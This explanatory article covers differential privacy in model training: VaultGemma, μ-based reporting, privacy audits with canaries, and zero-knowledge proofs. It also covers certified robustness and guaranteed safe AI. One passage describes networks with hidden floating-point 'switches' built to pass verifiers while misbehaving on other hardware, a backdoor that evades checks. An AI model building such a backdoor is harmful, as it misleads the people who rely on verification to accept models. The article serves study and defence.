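A rough calculation suggests that, for a model with n parameters and N training examples, the changed noise gives the attacker a shift of at most about √(2n)/N standard deviations per step. With 1.5 million parameters and 60,000 examples, one of the cases Wang and colleagues analysed theoretically, this is about 0.03. That is small for one step, but the shift grows with the square root of the number of steps and becomes substantial over a thousand. With VaultGemma's billion parameters and 12.7 billion sequences, it would be only about 0.001 over the entire training run.

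VaultGemma's guarantee avoids the problem if its divisor is fixed, because Google defines neighbouring datasets differently. Google compares the real data with a version in which one sequence is blank, so the number of sequences never changes. The Census Bureau did something similar when it treated the national total as public. The error that Wang and colleagues describe is therefore a mismatch between the proof's definition of neighbours and the program's arithmetic. Cebere and colleagues had found a version of it in Opacus, which reported an ε of about 1.2 on a small dataset when an attack showed that the true value was at least about 2.5. Developers can fix the error by choosing a constant divisor in advance. They also need to check their version of Opacus, since the library has used at least three different divisors.

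### One number in place of ε and δ

Even a correct pair of ε and δ can give a poor picture of the protection, as the census figure of 19.61 did. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report Gaussian differential privacy instead. Its single parameter, μ (mu), is the distance between two bell curves, like the shift of 2.29 behind the estimate of the census attacker's success. The guarantee limits every attack to

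power ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ),

where α is the false positive rate and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a later set of the Bureau's settings, from August 2022, Gomez and colleagues calculate μ = 2.702.

Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, gives an example of how the usual format misleads. Of two procedures that add Gaussian noise, the one with the larger ε can be more private if its δ is much smaller:

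| Published guarantee | μ | Limit on success from ε and δ alone | Actual limit on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 6, δ = 10⁻⁵ | 1.31 | 0.998 | 0.155 |
| ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁹ | 1.26 | 0.9997 | 0.143 |

Both limits assume a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Someone comparing the two values of ε would choose the less private procedure.

Two developers can also publish the same ε and δ for models that leak very different amounts. Gomez and colleagues examine an image classifier with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false positive rate of 10 per cent, no attack on it can succeed more than 61 per cent of the time, but another procedure with the same ε and δ could allow attacks to succeed 99.95 per cent of the time.

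A regulator used to pure ε would need a way to convert it to μ. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) recommends dividing ε by five as a cautious rule, so a limit of ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2. It suggests dividing by three where very rare events do not matter.

The format does not suit every system. It describes randomised yes-or-no answers poorly, and it cannot describe a procedure that occasionally publishes a whole record. For DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues expect a close fit when σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, so Google would have to check whether a single μ describes its guarantee well. Like ε, μ does not show whether the unit protected is a sequence or a person.

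### What private training costs

VaultGemma is much less capable than a comparable model without privacy. Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, which has about the same number of parameters, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
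| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

Google says this matches the performance of non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since Gemma 3 is also a newer design. But the gap is largest in general knowledge, as one would expect, because DP-SGD makes it hard to learn facts that appear only a few times.

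A model that has failed to learn a fact may invent one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and prompted it to write articles on the same topics. A second model checked each claim against the original article. For articles on recent AI systems, which could not have been in GPT-J's original training data, 37.7 per cent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8 per cent after differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-J scored 32.9 per cent, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable improvement on these topics.

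Human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic checker but found the same pattern. Among the better articles, the share of claims supported by the original fell from 54 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 32 per cent with private fine-tuning at ε = 16. A common measure of how well a model predicts text did not reflect this problem, and the private model sometimes scored better on it. A developer who reports only that measure could therefore truthfully claim that privacy did not reduce performance.

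The losses also fall unevenly. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* gives the example of a medical model, which will learn less about rare conditions. Clipping adds to the problem. Suppose a batch contains 98 patients with a common condition, each with a gradient of length 1, and two with a rare condition that the model handles badly, each with a gradient of length 10. Without clipping, the rare cases contribute up to 20 to the total and the common ones up to 98. With a clipping limit of 1, the rare cases contribute at most 2, which the noise can easily hide.

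Ramesh and colleagues measured this kind of difference across topics rather than groups of people. Going from ordinary fine-tuning to ε = 8 reduced performance by 6.1 percentage points on the AI topics but only 2.6 on science topics, which were probably in GPT-J's pretraining data. An average over all topics would have hidden the larger loss, just as state totals hid errors in the census counts for small areas.

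Reports of accuracy need checking too. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 recent methods whose inventors claimed the best results for private image classifiers. They reproduced the results of all 11 in the original settings, but only seven methods fully achieved the claimed improvement on other datasets or models. The noise added for privacy makes results vary from run to run, so one lucky run can make a method look better than it is. Running each test many times is slow, since one pass over the data can take 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training.

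### Few models have a guarantee

These drawbacks help explain why formal guarantees are rare. As of late 2026, no developer of a leading model appears to have claimed one for its pretraining data. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining a year after its release. It has a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

Private training is more practical for small models with a narrow task. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* introduced a system for training on data from people's phones. Google already uses it for its keyboard app, Gboard. The phones encrypt the data, and only a sealed part of Google's servers can decrypt it. Before any phone uploads data, Google must record in a public log which programs may process it, and the servers receive the decryption keys only if they run one of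 those programs. Outsiders can therefore inspect the code that adds the noise.

A Korean-language summary, *Google의 TEE 기반 연합 학습(FL) 외부에서 검증 가능한 차등 프라이버시로 Gboard 모델* (2026), reports a trial with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best version of the new system reduced ρ from 0.641 to 0.215 and the training time from two months to three weeks, with no change in typing speed. If the noise is Gaussian, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1 per cent would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 12 per cent.

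The Gboard system gives outsiders a way to check that the published program is the one that handled the data, which neither the Census Bureau nor the VaultGemma team did. Outsiders still need some trust, because the sealed hardware may leak data through side channels such as timing, Google can still supply some private instructions while the program runs, and Google promises only its best efforts to delete data on schedule. The models trained this way so far have at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

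## How can an outsider test a privacy guarantee on a model?

Google lets outsiders check which program handled the data for Gboard, but few other developers allow this. Without such a check, an outsider has to trust the published ε or test it by attacking the model, an experiment researchers call a privacy audit. The published ε comes from a proof and is an upper limit on the leak, while a successful attack gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the published ε, the claim is false, even if the proof looks correct.

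### From error rates to a lower limit

Most audits of models use membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular example was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it is trained on, so an unusually small error on an odd example suggests that the training data included it. The auditor chooses an example that a model would get wrong unless it had memorised it, such as a photo of a cat with the label "lorry". Researchers call this example a canary. The auditor trains the model many times and tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to include the canary. After each run, the auditor guesses that the canary was included if the model's error on it is below a threshold.

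A guess of "planted" is an alarm, like the attacker's alarm about Jessie's record. It has a false positive rate (FPR) and a power, which auditors call the true positive rate (TPR). Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of at least 0.30 and a false positive rate of at most 0.01, and δ is tiny. Then ε is at least ln(30), or about 3.4. This refutes a claim that ε = 2, which would limit the true positive rate to about 0.074. The 3.4 is only a lower bound on ε, and a better attack might raise it to 5 or 50.

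The auditor also has to allow for chance. With 100 runs of each kind, 30 correct alarms and one false alarm give observed rates of 0.30 and 0.01, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rates could be as close as 0.21 and 0.054. The lower limit is then only 1.4, too low to refute the claim. With 1,000 runs of each kind and the same observed rates, the limit is 2.7. *Canaries in the Bank*, a 2026 paper on auditing protection for whole users, sets out this cautious version of the formula. It also applies the formula to the guess "not planted" and takes the larger of the two results. If the unit of privacy is a person, the auditor has to plant all the records of one invented person.

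### Why large claims are hard to refute

Even an auditor who never makes a mistake can't conclude that the FPR is zero. After n runs without a false alarm, it could still be about 3.7/n. Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, note that 1,000 perfect trials can therefore show an ε of at most 5.6. The number of trials needed grows with e^ε:

| Claimed ε | Perfect trials of each kind needed to reach it |
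|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | about 200 |
| 8 | about 11,000 |
| 17 | about 89 million |

A claimed epsilon near 17, like the one for the census redistricting data, is therefore almost impossible to refute with this test, even if the program adds no noise. The test is even less informative if the program works as intended, because the census noise almost never produces such a revealing outcome.

An auditor can do much better by assuming something about the noise. Suppose an attacker could rerun the redistricting system 1,000 times with each version of Jessie's record. With the threshold halfway between the two bell curves, the attacker would make about 126 mistakes in each thousand, so both error rates are at most 0.148 after allowing for luck. The plain formula gives ln(0.852/0.148), or 1.75. But if the noise is Gaussian, the distance between the curves is at least

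μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR) = 2.09,

which corresponds to an ε of about 15 at the Bureau's δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The same 2,000 trials give both numbers. The second is higher because the assumption fills in the tails of the curve, which nobody could observe.

If a bug makes the noise non-Gaussian, however, the result may not be a valid lower limit. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) give counterexamples in which this shortcut fails in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. They also warn against choosing the best threshold on the same runs that produce the final result, which many studies do. Both shortcuts can make the lower limit too high, so an auditor accusing a developer of a false claim should avoid them or also report the result without them.

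### An audit that exposed a bug

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a new training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its inventors reported 98.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 30 times stronger than the previous best.

The auditors took 25 other digit images, gave them wrong labels and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner of each. They trained 1,000 models with each image to see which was easiest to detect, and more models to choose a detection threshold. They then discarded these models so that the selection could not bias the result, and trained 100,000 new models with the best image and 100,000 without it. The attack correctly flagged the image in 4,922 of the models trained with it and wrongly flagged it in 174 of those trained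 without it. After a very strict allowance for chance, the lower bound on ε was 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The whole experiment took 50 hours on eight graphics processors, but 1,000 models, requiring about eight processor-hours, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence. The inventors had published their code, which made the audit much easier. They accepted the finding.

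The cause was a mistake in the sensitivity. The program averaged the errors over each batch, which already divided every example's gradient by the batch size, and then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Because ρ depends on the square of the noise, settings that should have used ρ = 0.00001 per training step used about 168, compared with a budget of 2.63 for the entire census redistricting release. An audit result of 2.79 therefore proved the claim false but gave little idea of how badly the protection had failed.

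Tramèr and colleagues also point out that if the attack had failed, that would not have confirmed the guarantee. Differential privacy must hold for every possible example, and they had tried only 25.

### Watching every step

It is feasible to train thousands of models that recognize handwritten digits, but not thousands of large language models. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of training runs to two by observing every training step.

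Their auditor plants a gradient instead of an image. The gradient is all zeros except for one entry, which equals the clipping limit. At each step, the program calculates one noisy update with this gradient and one without. The auditor looks only at the chosen entry, which contains either noise alone or noise plus the clipping limit. Each step gives a new pair of observations, so one run can replace thousands. The auditor then works out how much a single step leaks and uses the usual privacy accounting to get a limit for the whole run.

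Nasr and colleagues also replaced the plain formula with one that uses the known shape of the noise. In one test, the plain formula needed 100 million observations to get close to the proven ε, and the new one needed 1,000. The table compares the two for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, along with a later method that uses a single run:

| Claimed ε | Plain formula | Formula using the shape of the noise | One training run |
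|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | – |

The gap matters when an auditor is looking for bugs. Nasr and colleagues put three faults into programs that claimed ε = 1.27. When a program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, every test found a violation, but only their test showed that ε was above 35. When the noise generator had only 100 possible starting values, their test found the fault and the plain formula missed it. When the noise was slightly too small, their test detected the violation at a true ε of 1.57, while the older tests missed it even at 2.17.

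These results depend on access that an outsider rarely has. When the auditors could plant only an image and see only the final model, they trained 2,000 models and found a lower limit on ε of about 1.6, against a claimed value of 8. The debugging tests also put the planted gradient into every batch, so they could not detect faults in how a program draws its batches, such as shuffling the data while publishing the ε for random draws.

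### One run with many planted examples

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a test that uses thousands of planted examples at once. The auditor tosses a coin for each example, trains one model on those that come up heads, and ranks all the examples by how strongly the model's outputs suggest it was trained on them. The auditor then guesses "included" for the examples at the top and "excluded" for those at the bottom, and may skip the uncertain ones in the middle.

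If the training satisfies ε-differential privacy, each guess about whether a planted example was used in training is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1 this is 73 per cent, so an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should get about 731 right at best. If 900 are right, ε is at least about 2.0 at 95 per cent confidence. Earlier researchers who planted several examples in one run had to assume that the guesses were independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the calculation is valid without this assumption, apart from a small correction for δ.

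They planted 5,000 examples among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, this reduced the model's accuracy from 78 to 76 per cent. The lower limits in the table's last column come from this experiment, in which the auditor could again see every step and plant gradients.

Large claims are still hard to test with a single run. Even if all 5,000 guesses were right, the lower limit would be about 7.4, and reaching 17 would take more than 70 million correct guesses. Planted examples can also interfere with each other, which *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) identifies as the main obstacle to accurate one-run audits. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin toss as a bit that the auditor tries to read through a noisy channel and works out when one run can be enough.

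### What audits can and cannot do now

Annamalai and colleagues (2025) judge audits by three standards. An efficient audit needs only one or two runs. In an end-to-end audit, the auditor supplies the data and examines the final output without changing the program. A tight audit finds a lower limit close to the true ε. They identified 45 relevant papers and found that audits had met all three standards only for simple procedures, such as adding Gaussian noise to a number. For DP-SGD with a claimed ε of 8, the best one-run audit found a lower limit of about 4.5, even with access to every step.

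Part of the difficulty is that researchers often don't know the exact ε for shuffled data. If an audit finds an ε of 3 and the proof gives 8, the attack may be weak or the proof may overstate the leak, and the audit can't show which. The guide also criticises the statistics in many studies, some of which report no confidence level.

Liu and Xiong have since reported an audit that needs only one run and the model's outputs, yet matches methods that use thousands of runs, on both images and text. They get this result by training the model on a separate, artificial task of matching random pairs. This tests a training program well, but it doesn't measure how much a particular finished model leaks about its real data.

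Modi and colleagues are more optimistic than the guide about existing audits. They count a lower limit within about 30 per cent of the proven ε as nearly tight, and they cite audits that reach this while seeing only the final model. Their own experiments raise a different problem. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the most unusual training examples, such as those with the largest gradients. The filter scores each example using only that example and the current model, which is already private. So two datasets that differ in one example still differ in at most one after filtering, and the proven ε stays the same.

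The lower limits from the audits fell sharply. All the models in this table had a proven ε of 10:

| Planted image | Data | Lower limit without filter | Lower limit with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the model | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Built to differ from the other data | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

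In most of their tests, accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filter makes training more private than anyone can prove or the audits miss some privacy leaks. Both may be true. The filter probably removes the planted image early, which protects it and would protect a real person with an equally odd record. But the audit then reveals little about people whose records stay in the training data.

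Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower the auditable ε as well as the provable one. This could improve protection, but it would also make audits weaker evidence, because adjusting a model until the known attacks fail shows only that those attacks fail. Modi and colleagues accept that their measure changes as attacks change and offers no guarantee against new ones.

### Weak attacks make informal defences look good

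Weak attacks are a serious problem when testing defences that have no proof, because attack results are the only evidence that those defences work. Desfontaines's *Paper highlight* summarises a study in which Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr retested several informal defences with stronger attacks. The new attacks succeeded 7 to 53 times as often as those in the original evaluations.

One reason was that the original evaluations measured average risk. Imagine an attack that identifies 10 unusual people in a group of 1,000 with certainty but is right only half the time for everyone else. Those 10 people have no privacy, yet the attack's average accuracy is only 50.5 per cent, which makes it look harmless. The original evaluations also used simple attacks that were not adapted to each defence, and compared the defences with badly tuned versions of DP-SGD. When Aerni and his co-authors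 tuned DP-SGD to match the other methods' accuracy, it gave the best protection against their attacks, even at ε = 10⁸, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee any privacy.

Desfontaines blames incentives more than dishonesty. Researchers who invent a defence have to do extra work to find a better attack on it, and finding one only makes their paper less impressive. Companies that sell privacy software may have the same incentive.

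Modi and colleagues repeated an attack on one such defence, HAMP, which hides how confident a model is in its answers. The attack ignores confidence scores. It flips and shifts an image in 18 ways and checks how often the model still labels it correctly, since the model does so more often for images from its training data. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack detected 28.5 per cent of the planted images. A test that relied on confidence scores could have made HAMP look safe.

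### What access an auditor needs

The same model can pass or fail an audit depending on what the auditor can see and change:

| Access | What it allows | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the finished model | Searching for copied text and guessing membership | No valid lower limit on ε unless chance decided which examples went in |
| Final weights | Calculating the model's exact error on any example | The same |
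| Planting examples in the real training run | A one-run audit of the actual model | Weak results if the auditor sees only the final model |
| Every training step | Much tighter limits | The developer has to reveal or record internal data |
| Retraining | Comparing many runs with and without one example | Too expensive for large models |

Randomly choosing which examples go into training gives an auditor a fair comparison. Suppose someone tests a language model with news articles from before and after its training data ends. The model may predict the older articles better simply because its training data covered the same events and names. The test would then detect an article's date rather than whether the model trained on it. If a coin toss decides whether each example is included, the two groups differ only by chance. Researchers are trying to audit models without new training runs, and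 *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) cites a paper from the same year called *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

An audit can refute a guarantee but never confirm it. A developer can offer stronger evidence with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a program carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. For DP-SGD, it works roughly like this:

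1. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data and the initial weights. Any later change to either would no longer match the fingerprint.
2. The developer and the outside checker both contribute random numbers, which the program combines to choose batches and generate noise. The developer therefore can't pick convenient noise, and the checker can't predict it.
3. For each step, the developer proves that the program used the right batch, clipped every gradient, added the noise and updated the weights correctly.
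4. The checker confirms that the last update produced the model that the developer is releasing.

Such a proof would catch missing noise, noise on the wrong scale and batches that are not random, including faults too small for an audit to detect. It would not show that the fingerprint covers all the data the developer used, that each person appears only once, or that an earlier stage of training was private. It certifies only that the program followed the specification, so if the privacy theorem contains an error, such as a divisor that changes with the number of examples, the proof will certify the wrong ε.

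The main drawback is the amount of computation a proof requires. Confidential-DPproof, a system that Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues presented in 2024, took about 100 hours to certify an image classifier with 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Training VaultGemma took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token, and a full proof would have to cover all of them. No developer appears to have produced one for a language model of that size. Sealed hardware like Gboard's needs much less computation because the program runs almost normally, but outsiders then have to trust the hardware instead of the mathematics.

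### Testing a large language model today

Most leading models have no ε for an outsider to test. An outsider with access to a model's outputs can still look for memorised text, as Diwan and colleagues did with VaultGemma, but finding some does not by itself refute a guarantee that covers single sequences.

An outside auditor could prepare a better test before a developer collects its data. The auditor would write 2,000 passages of random text, toss a coin for each and publish only those that come up heads. Once the model is released, the auditor would choose the 1,000 passages they are most confident about and guess whether each had been published. Under a claim of ε = 2, like VaultGemma's, at most 88 per cent of the guesses should be right on average, so about 900 correct guesses would be strong evidence against the claim. If the developer's software failed to collect some of the published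 passages, the test would still be valid but less likely to find a violation.

The test would fail if other websites copied the passages or the developer included them in the training data more than once. With two copies of each passage, the limit on correct guesses rises from 88 to 98 per cent. Only the developer can check how often each passage appeared in the data, so even this test needs some cooperation.

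With more cooperation from the developer, a one-run audit of the real model is practical. The developer could let an outside auditor choose 5,000 sequences and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it, then mix the included ones into the billions in the training data. They would be such a small share of the data that they should hardly affect the model. The auditor could score all 5,000 with the final weights or, for a tighter limit, with records from each training step. Annamalai and colleagues cite a study by Panda and co-authors that used the one-run method on large language models.

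The auditor could also run the developer's training program on a small model, where thousands of runs are practical. Testing each noise-adding step separately, as Cebere and colleagues do for software libraries, would take even less computation. Either test could reveal a mistake like the one in Backpropagation Clipping before the developer trains the large model. The developer would then have to show, for example with a public log and sealed hardware, that the large model came from the same program with the same settings.

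## Do formal safety claims about AI systems have the same weak points?

Developers try to prove several properties of AI systems, including privacy. Researchers can also prove that small changes to an image will not change a classifier's answer, which is called certified robustness. Others propose guaranteed safe AI, in which powerful AI systems would come with a proof that they will not cause serious harm. Like the census guarantee, both approaches depend on chosen parameters, software and a specification, which is the precise statement that the proof establishes.

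### Proving that an answer does not change

Image classifiers are easy to fool. An attacker can alter a photo so slightly that nobody notices, yet the network gives a different answer. Developers can train a network to resist known attacks, but a new attack may still work. A robustness certificate covers every attack within a stated limit. For an input x and a radius r, it is a proof that

the network gives x′ the same label as x, for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

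The bars stand for the distance between two images. Some researchers use the largest change to any one colour value, so a radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Others use straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (Papers usually write ε for the radius, but it has nothing to do with the privacy budget.)

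Nobody can check all the permitted images one by one. Bound propagation instead replaces each input value with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the simplest version, which uses ordinary interval arithmetic. In this invented network with two inputs, z is the lead of the label "stop sign" over the label "speed limit":

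| Quantity | Original input | Range at radius 0.1 | Range at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ = the larger of 0 and 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| h₂ = the larger of 0 and x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| z = h₁ − h₂ | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.4 |

At a radius of 0.1, z stays positive, so every permitted input keeps the label "stop sign". At 0.2, the computed range of z includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. The label is still safe at 0.2, because the true minimum of z is 0.2. The computed range is too wide because the method combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both.

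A complete verifier avoids this problem by splitting the range into smaller pieces until it finds a proof or a counterexample, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with network size. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports cutting one training method's total verification time on the CIFAR-10 images from 1,311 hours to 208.

Randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it treats the network as a black box:

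1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Have the network label each copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit p on that label's true share of the votes.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer up to a straight-line distance of r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Moving the image by a distance d shifts all the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, the winning label's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than r. The census calculation used the same mathematics, with two versions of Jessie's record in place of two nearby images. *Position* (2025), which gives a slightly more general formula for r, lists differential privacy among the ways to derive such certificates.

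*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.25 and a 0.1 per cent chance of error. If 9,000 copies get the same label, p is about 0.89 and the radius is 0.31. If all 10,000 agree, the radius is still only 0.80, and a million unanimous copies would raise it to 1.09. Certifying a large radius and refuting a large ε both take many samples because they require evidence about very rare events.

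### What the radius leaves out

The mathematics does not determine the radius, just as it does not determine ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) tested classifiers on ImageNet at straight-line distances of 36/255 and 1 because earlier researchers had used those values. It certified correct answers for 41.2 per cent of images at the smaller radius and 22.4 per cent at the larger one. A developer who advertises "certified robustness" without stating the radius has therefore disclosed very little.

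A radius is easier to interpret than ε because anyone can look at the altered images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a distance of 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale, which few people could see. But an attacker who doesn't need to hide has no reason to stay within the limit. For example, a sticker on a real stop sign can change some colour values by 200 steps.

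The choice of distance also excludes harmless-looking changes. Moving an image one pixel to the side barely alters it for a human viewer, but some values along the edge of a black letter on a white background change by the full 255 steps, so a certificate at 8/255 does not cover the shift. The Bureau left a similar gap when it published some figures exactly, but this one is probably more important in practice.

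A robustness certificate also does not show that the network's answer is right. A network that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, so it is robust at any radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network is right and the verifier can prove the answer is stable.

### What certified models lose

Melis and colleagues trained networks for certification with the help of "teacher" networks of the same design. The teachers had learned to resist attacks but had no certificates. The radius here is the largest change to any one colour value:

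| Test images | Radius | Teacher's accuracy | Certified network's accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

At 8/255, a more specialised design in their comparison reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4 per cent, still well under half of the images.

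The teacher for that setting is more accurate than the certified network on unaltered images. It also does better against a strong set of standard attacks, getting 42.0 per cent of images right compared with 36.7 per cent. However, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for the teacher, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The teacher's accuracy under the worst possible attack is proven only to be at most 42.0 per cent, while the certified network's is proven to be between 35.8 and 36.7 per cent.

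The certificate is worth the lost accuracy to a buyer who expects attacks to improve. Otherwise, the teacher is the better choice. As with the census, some of the loss in accuracy comes from the method, because developers have to train the network to be easy to verify as well as robust.

Larger networks help improve accuracy. Hu and colleagues built one with two billion parameters in which one label's lead over another changes by at most K times the distance between two images. K plays the same role as sensitivity in a privacy proof. If the lead is f(x), the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K, so with K = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5. In their ImageNet tests at a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 22.4 per cent, up from 14.2 per cent for the earlier network of this type, and ordinary accuracy was 41.0 per cent, up from 18.8 per cent.

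### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers model the network using real-number arithmetic, but the network runs on floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can therefore break a robustness proof, as it broke the guarantees of several privacy libraries.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the complete verifier MIPVerify. They dimmed images it had certified until it could only just prove that the network's answer was stable. They then searched within the permitted radius for the image closest to a change of label, and altered it at random by amounts of around one five-millionth until the computed label flipped. The attack produced a counterexample to the verifier's claim in 82 of 320 cases (64 certified images, each tested with five ways of running the network). One fast method of calculation accounted for 32 of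 the 82.

These images lay at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so an ordinary photo is much less likely to have the problem. A less precise verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds left a margin. Jia and Rinard warn that trying to create a margin by certifying a radius of 0.1 and advertising 0.09999 offers no guarantee. They also built a separate network that made CROWN certify incorrectly.

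Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that even a verifier that accounts for its own rounding errors can wrongly certify a network. They gave a digit classifier a hidden switch that calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. Because of rounding, the result is 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers. The network behaved normally only if the result was 1, so it classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly on a 64-bit system and 0.11 per cent on a 32-bit one.

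Other switches depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. One network got 0.11 per cent right when a graphics processor handled images one at a time, and 98.11 per cent when it handled them in batches of ten. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them caught this network, but all missed the switch based on precision and the hardest of the three based on order. (That last switch did not go off in any of the eight environments they tried, though the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow it to.)

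An honest developer is unlikely to build such a switch by accident. The danger is greater for a company that relies on a verifier's approval to accept a model from an untrusted supplier. Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, since the deployed network would still round its numbers. The verifier has to match the precision and order of operations of the real system, which can vary from one run to the next. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting networks to a fixed grid of values coarse enough to round away any errors, much as the Bureau used only whole numbers.

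### Guaranteed safe AI

A robustness certificate covers only a network's outputs, and people care more about what happens as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to prove things about consequences. A guaranteed safe system has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
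- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In an invented example, a self-driving car follows another car at 20 metres per second. The specification is that the two never touch. The world model assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, and that the self-driving car reacts within half a second and brakes at 6. The car ahead needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The self-driving car needs 10 metres while it reacts and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to brake. A verifier can therefore prove that a gap of 18.4 metres is enough.

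If the car ahead hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the self-driving car crashes because it needs 43.3 metres to stop and has less than that. The proof is correct, but the world model did not include the lorry. The specification also omits the car behind, which may be unable to stop if the self-driving car brakes hard.

Real systems would need a more detailed specification, usually one that sets a tolerable level of risk, such as one collision in a billion kilometres. Like ε, that number is a choice about how much protection is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues write that it should ideally be set by society through collective deliberation rather than by a body like the Bureau's internal committee.

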